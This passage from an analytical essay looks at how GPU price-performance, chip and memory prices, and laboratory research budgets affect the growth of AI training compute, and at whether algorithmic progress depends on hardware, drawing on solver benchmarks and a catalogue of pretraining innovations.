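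These figures also don't fit well with a possible defense of his claim, that all the gains since 2018 came from features designers can add only once. The A100 already had tensor cores, the measure cancels the usual gain from using fewer bits, and faster memory does not raise peak speed. His claim best fits the period between the A100 and the H100, when performance per dollar improved by only about 27% in total.

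Prices also depend on how much profit the seller takes. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, 2.5 times the GB300's score, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, Nvidia keeps 75% of its sales revenue after production costs. If it kept 50%, it could halve its prices, which would double performance per dollar without any change to the chips. Amazon's in-house chips suggest slower recent progress. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, quotes the company's claim that Trainium3, which began shipping in 2026, offers 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2. Trainium2 sales began in early 2024, so the improvement is roughly 14% to 18% a year.

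### Rental prices and the memory shortage of 2026

For laboratories that rent their chips, however, computation has recently become more expensive. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar rented 28% less computation on the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for models such as Anthropic's Claude, and to newly funded laboratories looking for GPUs. The rental price of the newer B200 rose faster, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring, according to the investor Tunguz.

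Renters also gained less than buyers from moving to a newer generation. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, reports median rates for August 2026 of $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200. At those rates, a B200 delivered about 1.4 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100. At Epoch AI's purchase prices for 2025, a GB200 delivered nearly 1.8 times as much.

Rental figures vary a lot by source. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median listing for a group of chips including the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although the mix of chips changed over that time. Used hardware normally gets cheaper as better hardware arrives, so a rise in H100 rents shows that demand grew faster than supply and is not evidence that chips have stopped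 improving.

Purchase prices are now rising too, mainly because of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, which is used in ordinary computers and, in stacked form, in HBM. DRAM contract prices rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and were projected to rise another 58% to 63% in the second, according to *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* in Tom's Hardware. That would triple the price in half a year. The price of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, rose by about 20%.

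In August, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that many servers with Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. Nvidia did not comment. If the price of an unchanged server rises 15%, its performance per dollar falls 13%. That would cancel about four months of progress if performance per dollar improves 49% a year, or six months if it improves 30%. This would be a one-time setback if prices then settled, but Akash Network cites a TrendForce forecast that server memory will keep getting more expensive through the second half of 2027.

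Rubin may be affected more. Akash Network also cites Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million and a GB300 rack $3.99 million, with memory content up by about 435%. Both racks hold 72 GPUs. The Rubin rack's value depends on the number format. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 GPU does about 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, and the table assumes that it only matches the B200 at 8 and 16 bits.

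| Number format | Rubin's speed relative to the GB300 | Performance per dollar relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6× | 0.8× |
| 8-bit | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| 4-bit | 2.3× | 1.2× |

For the newest generation, performance per dollar would have risen by 80% at 8 bits but fallen at 16 bits, where Dettmers's claim would hold. All three ratios are based on secondhand reports of a bank's estimates, and there is little to check them against yet. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

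### Performance per watt

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubled every two years, and reported that the H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt.

The true rate may be somewhat lower than 40% a year. Epoch AI's overview repeats that figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29%. In its example, a B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as an A100 from four years earlier, which implies about 32%. For whole supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that energy efficiency grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips.

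Performance per dollar and performance per watt have risen at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips has drawn roughly the same power from one generation to the next. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much electricity, even though newer chips are more efficient.

### Splitting the growth of compute

Suppose training compute grows 4.1× a year and price-performance 1.3×. Measured in logarithms, as in the growth identity, better chips then supply

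$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 4.1} = \frac{0.262}{1.411} \approx 19\%$$

of the growth. The other 81% comes from higher spending and longer use of the chips, which together grow about 3.15× a year.

Uncertainty in the inputs does not change the conclusion much. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The last two rows below pair each end of that interval with the opposite end of the price-performance interval.

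| Training compute per year | Price-performance per year | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 1.3× | 19% |
| 5× | 1.49× | 25% |
| 6× | 1.36× | 17% |
| 4× | 1.66× | 37% |

The share can be much larger for the industry as a whole. The next table uses Epoch AI's sales data to compare all chips bought in one year with those bought the year before.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Total compute bought | Share from better chips |
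|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 57% |

Compute growth held up in 2025 mainly because Blackwell chips arrived as spending growth slowed. Without better chips, purchased compute would have grown 1.6-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Growth in compute for the largest training runs depends less on better chips, because a company can devote more of its chips to one run or train for longer, even when the industry's total spending rises slowly.

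A halt in chip gains would thus be a modest setback for training at first. With the illustrative inputs, growth would drop from 4.1× to 3.15× a year, and a thousandfold increase in compute would take six years instead of just under five. But once companies can no longer raise spending or lengthen training, better chips supply all the remaining growth. A tenfold increase would then take almost nine years if price-performance improved 30% a year, and just under six at 49%. If chips had stopped improving as well, a training run with a fixed budget would never get any bigger. (Companies could still build up their stock of chips by buying the same number each year, at least until old ones wore out.)

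### Chip gains and the cost of scaling

Dettmers argues that better GPUs used to offset the exponential cost of scaling but no longer do. To offset it fully, price-performance would have had to grow nearly as fast as compute, but it always grew much more slowly.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, presumably AlexNet. Compute therefore grew about 5.3× a year. Even if performance per dollar had grown 78% a year over that period, the old pace in Grace's figures, computation would have become only 100 times cheaper, and the cost of a leading training run would still have risen about 6,000-fold. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5× a year since 2020.

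Training costs were already growing exponentially while chips were improving quickly. Developers could afford this because the early runs were so cheap. Dettmers's historical claim is wrong, but his argument that spending cannot multiply forever doesn't depend on it. Chip gains do affect how much compute companies can reach before spending stops growing. Suppose the budget for a training run can grow another hundredfold, which takes four years at 3.15× a year. If chips improve 30% a year over that time, the final run uses about 286 times as much compute as today's, compared with 100 times if they don't improve.

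Predictions of when funding will limit compute growth have a poor record. CSET thought a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and large models caused communication bottlenecks between processors. Training compute has since kept growing at about the rate CSET considered unsustainable. Still, the sums are now far larger, so companies' past success in finding the money is weaker evidence that they can do so again.

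### How long spending can grow

The largest cloud companies spend nearly all the cash their operations generate on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in early 2026 that this capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They could still spend more after that by using savings, borrowing or selling shares, but further growth would depend more on what investors and lenders believe about future profits.

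*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. The hardware cost of leading systems had been rising 1.9× a year and their power needs 2×. If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Two years later, the cost would be above $700 billion. By comparison, buyers worldwide were spending about $240 billion a year on the chips Epoch AI tracks, at the rate of the last quarter of 2025. Spending could perhaps follow its trend to 2030, but it is hard to see how it could do so for another decade.

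Chip supply also limits the pace. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Manufacturers could have made more processors. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst he had seen in 25 years. Growth in the compute sold each quarter, already down to 2.5× a year, may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Supply can also jump. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the compute it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

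A single training run still has plenty of room to grow within that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the chips bought in 2025 had the combined performance of about 16 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could do about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run when it compiled the figure, used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 0.25% of that. If training runs grow 5× a year and chip sales grow 2.5×, the largest run's share would double every year and take more than eight years to reach 100%. Companies would hit a limit earlier because they also need chips to serve users and run experiments. For the next few years, though, the cost of a run seems a tighter constraint than the global chip supply.

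Electricity and construction add delays. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, at $35 billion. The supercomputer projected for 2030 would need as much power as eight such sites. So far, builders have kept up. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months over the same period (3.3× a year).

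The largest known projects suggest slower growth. The biggest data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2× a year, though companies may have larger undisclosed plans. Bloomberg's report also mentions project delays, labour shortages, tighter capital markets and local opposition. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

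A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies are now paying for much of the capacity they will use in 2028. If they cut spending tomorrow, compute would keep growing for a while. Chip progress might also slow later, because Nvidia and its suppliers fund development out of sales. But weaker demand would give buyers more bargaining power, and a fall in sellers' profit margins could make computation cheaper for some years even if chips didn't improve.

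## Whether algorithms and hardware advanced together before deep learning

Slower hardware progress would hold AI back most if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. The oldest evidence that hardware and algorithms advance together comes from ordinary computer science, before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) came to dominate AI in the 2010s. In 2013, Hanson pointed out that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, so computation per dollar had grown 41% a year. Algorithms in many fields seemed to have improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two.

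Hanson found this odd, because the two come from such different places. Huge companies develop chips through tightly coordinated internal research. Algorithms come more from many small groups, who copy each other and mostly stick to their own problems. He thought the match called for a shared cause, and he considered four:

- Both technologies are digital, so engineers can use formal reasoning to improve them. But many other digital technologies have not improved nearly as fast.
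- Both kinds of researcher use software, so better tools could speed up both. But people in the two fields don't usually give their tools much of the credit.
- Better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible. Hanson had not heard anyone describe chip development this way.
- Better hardware makes better algorithms possible. Researchers always have decent ideas, but slow computers keep them from exploring most of them.

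He favoured the last explanation and thought it meant governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because algorithmic gains would follow anyway, though a little later. He also thought it left less room for software to make huge gains by improving itself.

### How faster machines could produce better algorithms

Hanson later added a second mechanism: researchers may already know a better algorithm that isn't worth using on a small computer.

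Suppose an old algorithm takes $n^2$ steps to process $n$ items, and a new one takes $1{,}000n$ because it does a lot of preparation for each item. If a computer can do a million steps in the time available, both algorithms can handle 1,000 items, and nobody has a reason to switch. On a computer 100 times as fast, the old algorithm can handle 10,000 items and the new one 100,000. For 100,000 items, the old algorithm would need 100 times as many steps, so someone measuring progress at that size would record a 100-fold algorithmic gain, even if the new algorithm had been in textbooks for decades.

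Algorithms and hardware seem to have advanced together in linear programming, which means finding the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a review of 1985 to 1995, which found that more computing power let developers implement more advanced algorithms and solve larger problems.

### The cases behind the match

Hanson took his evidence from a draft of a report by Grace. For the final version, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), she collected competition results, rating lists and published claims from six fields, and estimated that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that, though the estimates were very noisy. In some fields, such as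 factoring, she could not separate the two. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set the records also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990.

The next table lists cases for which Hanson or Grace cited separate figures for hardware and algorithms. The last column divides the logarithm of algorithmic growth by the logarithm of hardware growth, so 1 means that they improved at the same rate.

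| Problem | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Relative growth of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning, 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 1.5 |
| Linear programming, before 2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 1.1 |
| Sparse linear equations, 25 years | 10,000× | 1,000,000× | 1.5 |
| Motion of many bodies, 30 years | $10^7$× | $10^{10}$× | 1.4 |
| Models of magnetic spins, 1970–1995 | 1,000× | $10^7$× | 2.3 |

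Four of the five cases fall within Hanson's factor of two, but that is a loose standard because small differences in growth rates compound. In simulations of many moving bodies, algorithms contributed 1,000 times as much as hardware.

Algorithms improved more than hardware in every row, whereas Grace's overall estimate is that they improved about as much or less. The difference probably reflects how the examples were selected. Grace thought it very likely that someone had chosen the production-planning case because its gains were so large, and the magnetic-spin figures come from a document that argued for funding large simulations.

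Her data on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) show how much the choice of problems can affect measured progress. A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. On 189 problems that competition organisers reused between 2007 and 2011, the best solvers needed about 19% less time each year. But a researcher who picked problems to illustrate progress reported that the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, although faster computers may explain part of that.

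### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) directly measured the contributions of algorithms and hardware. They tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

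| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. But the two groups tied at 124 when the researchers counted every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve.

The fourth figure is more informative about Hanson's explanation. The newer computer let the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. MapleSat19, the best of the new solvers on the 2019 computer, was the worst of them on the 1999 one. Researchers who had only the older machine would therefore have preferred a different algorithm. Fichte and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned MapleSat19 heavily for modern hardware.

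This is good evidence that an algorithm's value depends on the computer it runs on, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The number of problems solved is a poor measure of speed, because a given speed-up can add many solved problems if they were already close to solvable. Many developers had also tuned their solvers on these problems, which probably favoured the newer solvers.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, made a similar comparison for linear programming and for mixed-integer programming, a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. To isolate hardware, they ran the same old program on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and a modern 3.6-gigahertz processor. The average time for 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a gain of about 20×. (With the new machine fully loaded, the gain was only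 about 9×.)

They then compared the best results from three solvers released between 2000 and 2003 with the best from four released in 2019 and 2020. Algorithms had become about 9 times as fast for linear programming and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programming. Over two decades, those gains equal 12% and 22% a year, compared with 16% for hardware. Algorithms therefore improved at 0.7 times the rate of hardware for linear programming and 1.3 times for mixed-integer programming, so Hanson's pattern held.

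The mixed-integer figure understates progress because the old solvers could not solve 156 of the 240 problems that the new ones could. But it also counts some hardware gains as algorithmic, because Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. A program written for one core runs no faster on eight until someone redesigns its algorithm. The speedup requires both the new chip and the redesign, so any division of the gain between them is partly arbitrary.

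### Uneven progress across algorithms

In 2010, scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson objected in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that the evidence came from linear solvers alone. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted an improvement whenever a new algorithm's worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size.

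Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone found a way to avoid checking an exponentially growing number of possibilities. The rest depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
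| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

These results weaken Hanson's premise. Algorithms in general did not keep pace with hardware, and some families of algorithms did not improve at all, which is hard to explain if faster computers always lead to better ideas. Some of these families had probably reached the mathematical optimum. For instance, researchers took only five years, from 1977 to 1982, to cut the number of steps needed to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum from about $n^3$ to about $n$. Any method has to read the whole list, so faster computers could not have led to a fundamentally better one.

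But the table also supports Hanson's second mechanism, that faster computers let people take on larger problems, where better algorithms have a bigger advantage. Sherry and Thompson put the total gain for finding a point's nearest neighbour at 15× for 100 items and about 4 million× for 100 million items.

The survey also leaves out the gains most likely to depend on hardware. It does not count algorithms that spread the same work across several processors or use less memory, and it excludes approximate methods. Mathematicians can prove most of the remaining progress on paper. Modern AI research relies much more on experiments, so the survey is a poor guide to how much it would suffer from slower chips.

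### Other reasons for similar rates

A shared cause such as economic growth or the speed at which people learn and share ideas is too general to explain both trends, because it would also have affected many technologies that improved far more slowly than computers.

Growing research effort within computing is a more plausible explanation. As computers become more useful, companies can afford to hire more chip engineers and more people to work on algorithms. The solver business has attracted new entrants, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists products launched since 2019 by Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo. If effort explains the match, a stall in chip progress would not slow algorithmic progress as long as the funding continued. Grace found research effort harder to measure than results and mostly collected results, so her data cannot show whether this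 explanation is right.

Even if hardware was the cause, the old comparisons don't show which aspect of it mattered. Most of these solvers ran on one computer, often on one core, so their developers could not make up for a slow processor by buying more processors, as an AI laboratory can. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence that algorithmic progress depends on price-performance alone rather than on total compute.

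### Whether algorithms slowed when hardware did

Fields in which hardware slowed while research continued would help separate the explanations. Hanson proposed such a test. In 2013, improvement in single processors had already slowed, but improvement in parallel hardware had not. He predicted that algorithms that work one step at a time would improve more slowly, while parallel ones would keep improving as before. He also predicted a comparable slowdown in algorithm progress generally once parallel hardware slowed too.

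Linear programming fits the first part of the prediction. In the production-planning case, processors gained about 58% a year and algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year. In the later comparison by Koch and colleagues, hardware gained only 16% a year and algorithms 12%. Grace also cited figures in which linear-programming algorithms improved little between 2004 and 2011, just after clock speeds stopped rising.

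Progress in mixed-integer programming seems to have slowed as well. Grace reports tests on 1,852 problems in which one commercial solver's speed roughly doubled each year between 1991 and 2007. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a total speedup of 780,000× from 1991 to 2015, excluding hardware gains. If both figures are right, the speedup after 2007 was only about 1.4× to 1.5× a year. That is still fast, though the figures may overstate progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the head of Gurobi, which sells such solvers, designed and analysed a well-known benchmark of this progress.

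Diminishing returns could explain both slowdowns equally well, and they can set in without a slowdown in hardware progress. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson tracked. That share fell in later decades, even though hardware kept improving smoothly. This counts against a strictly proportional link between hardware and algorithmic progress, at least for algorithms that researchers can develop on paper.

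Some evidence supports the parallel half of the prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming is still advancing as developers learn to use GPUs effectively. Dettmers's example, AlexNet, is more famous. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun described its method as his own "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He said the network got 15% of images wrong in a major competition, while everyone else got 25% wrong. He credited this success to an extremely efficient GPU implementation, which let the team train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying out improvements.

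## How much compute it takes to discover better algorithms

Language-model researchers can rarely prove on paper that a new method is better, so they train one model with it and one without it and compare the results. Each comparison uses compute, and this is the most direct way AI software could depend on hardware.

### From a small trial to a final run

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a new kind of layer in a network. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustments. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with $N$ parameters then needs

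$$C = 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

operations, so a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour.

| Parameters | Compute for one run (FLOP) | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 million | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.3 | $5 |
| 1.8 billion | $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 270 | $540 |
| 7 billion | $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 4,100 | $8,200 |
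| 70 billion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 410,000 | $820,000 |

The researcher starts at the smallest size and trains several pairs of models, with and without the new layer. If the idea fails there, testing it has used almost no compute. If it works, the researcher repeats the test at 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters and checks whether the compute-equivalent gain persists. One large trial may follow, usually together with other new methods, because methods that each help alone may help less in combination. The layer goes into the final training run only after these tests. That run can take tens of millions of GPU hours.

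According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that his team first tested ideas on a 1.8-billion-parameter model because it lacked the resources to run every experiment at 7 billion. By the formula above, each run at the larger size takes 15 times as much compute.

Small trials can mislead, partly because most gains are small. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2×. On Gundlach and colleagues' loss curve, a gain of that size would lower the 165-million-parameter model's loss from 3.14 to 3.10. Two runs of the same method also differ slightly because they start from different random parameters, so researchers need repeated runs to tell a real gain from luck.

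A small model may also lack the problem that a method solves. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to track earlier text. Its developers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. (The next section covers such methods.) Large models can also have problems that small ones don't. Moonshot AI adopted a new procedure for adjusting parameters that doubled how much its models learned from each token, but it had to fix unstable training to complete its trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

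Analysts disagree about how much large-scale testing researchers need. Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, noting that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs take place at the largest scale. Josephson replies that even a small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get. Both could be right, since researchers may be able to use experiments smaller than a final training run but still need larger ones over time.

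### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take less than half of the money that AI companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
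| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, to generating synthetic training data, and to models the companies never released, so it is an upper limit on experimental compute.

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. Epoch AI started from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research cost to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, including one for GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the extremes of those ranges give a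 cost for GPT-4.5 alone of $130 million to $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the total.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public, so their totals are more certain, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of each final run. One video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total, and without that model family the company's share drops to 12.2%. Denain and Wu also warn that spending is an imperfect measure of FLOP. A dollar of research probably buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training, because experiments crash, need debugging and leave chips idle between runs.

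Research also competes with serving users for chips. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for serving users in 2024. Given the figures above, that means about 74% of its compute spending went to R&D. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's total compute capacity quadrupled that year, so its R&D compute probably still grew more than 2.5-fold.

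Anthropic, by contrast, spent a growing share of its compute budget on R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 (66%), up from $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion a year earlier (52%). Anthropic does not separate experiments from final runs, and internal use includes staff running Claude for their own work. The company also says its customers want more compute than it has, so any chip it uses for research could be serving paying customers instead.

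A fivefold rise in one year is far more than better chips can explain. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, Anthropic's R&D compute would still have grown by a factor of 3.3 to 3.8 without any chip progress. For now, a laboratory's supply of experimental compute depends mostly on its budget and on how much it reserves for research.

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers had used to develop successful ideas. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. He listed 36 innovations in two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, including those inherited from earlier versions. All concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to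 predict text. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones at their release and their developers had described the training in detail.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He got some figures from the researchers themselves. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware. The transformer, for example, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, or five and a half days at full speed. At the high end, a 2024 method that trains models to predict several tokens at once took $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times as much.

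Nine of the 36 algorithms needed almost no compute to discover. Eight of these nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that it still learns. But many of them need a lot of chips for a short time. For example, one method for splitting a model across GPUs used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, the compute used grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett compares both with price-performance, which improved about 1.3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for 28% of the growth in compute used. If chips had not improved and budgets had grown as they did, compute per innovation would have risen about 1.95× a year.

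### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have stayed within various compute caps. About half would have stayed within a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half within a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The dates make this less reassuring. The next table sorts his entries by year. The second row is close to GPT-2's training compute.

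| Cap on total compute (FLOP) | Before 2023 (22 innovations) | 2023 (6) | 2024 (8) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 17 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 19 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| $2 \times 10^{23}$ | 22 | 6 | 7 | 35 |

If compute had been capped at GPT-2's level, researchers could still have discovered most of the innovations from before 2023, but none of the eight from 2024. The overall figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to what researchers could discover today under the same limit.

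The ideas that took little compute to discover may be gone, so that new ones need larger experiments, or researchers may use more compute because they have more. The catalogue can't distinguish between these explanations because it records the compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more FLOP, which at least partly fits the second explanation. In addition, at least six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which had large clusters and were about to build products on the results.

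The evidence on the hardware cap is more limited, because the table has hardware figures for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024. Of these, 13 fit within the cap of eight H100s and another is almost exactly at the limit. A further 13 innovations have no hardware figures, and nine of them used more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s take about a year to do $10^{23}$ FLOP, so it seems fair to count most of those nine as blocked. This still puts about half of the innovations within the cap, but mostly because of older work.

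If the trends continue, Barnett expects that by 2028 developing the median innovation will take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations that need almost no compute, the median would be $10^{24}$ FLOP, or about a month's work for such a cluster. This would be a minor expense for the largest laboratories. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used half of them for R&D, it could run about 870 experiments of this size at once.

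### Failed experiments and other omissions

Barnett adds up the compute used in published experiments, which leaves out most of the search that led to them. He doesn't count failed ideas or unpublished preliminary tests, and he calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used.

The missing part could be far larger than the catalogue. All the experiments in the catalogue add up to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D in 2024, excluding the final runs. At $2 per H100 hour and only 20% utilisation, that would buy about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or roughly 1,000 times the catalogue's total. Part of that spending went to synthetic data and unreleased models, and some probably produced discoveries that OpenAI kept secret. But the comparison suggests that the compute used in the published experiments behind a successful idea is a poor guide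 to how much a laboratory uses to find it.

Barnett's catalogue also often omits the compute used to check an algorithm later. One exception is fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. The experiments in the 2022 paper that introduced it took $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and DeepSeek used even more, $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, to validate it in 2024.

The catalogue also stops in December 2024 and covers only pretraining, so it omits the methods behind reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Barnett thought that experiments on such later training stages might need less compute, but he doubted that this would last. The early evidence leaves the amount very uncertain. For OpenAI's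 first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took from 1% to 30% of the compute of the underlying model. Denain and Wu note that reinforcement learning also leaves chips less busy, because the model has to generate its attempts token by token. An experiment may therefore occupy many GPUs while doing relatively few FLOP.

Some of the errors in Barnett's counts make a cap look more damaging than it would be, because he does not model how researchers could adapt. They could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier or let their chips run for longer. They might also look for different ideas that need little compute to test and help most when compute budgets are small.

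### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

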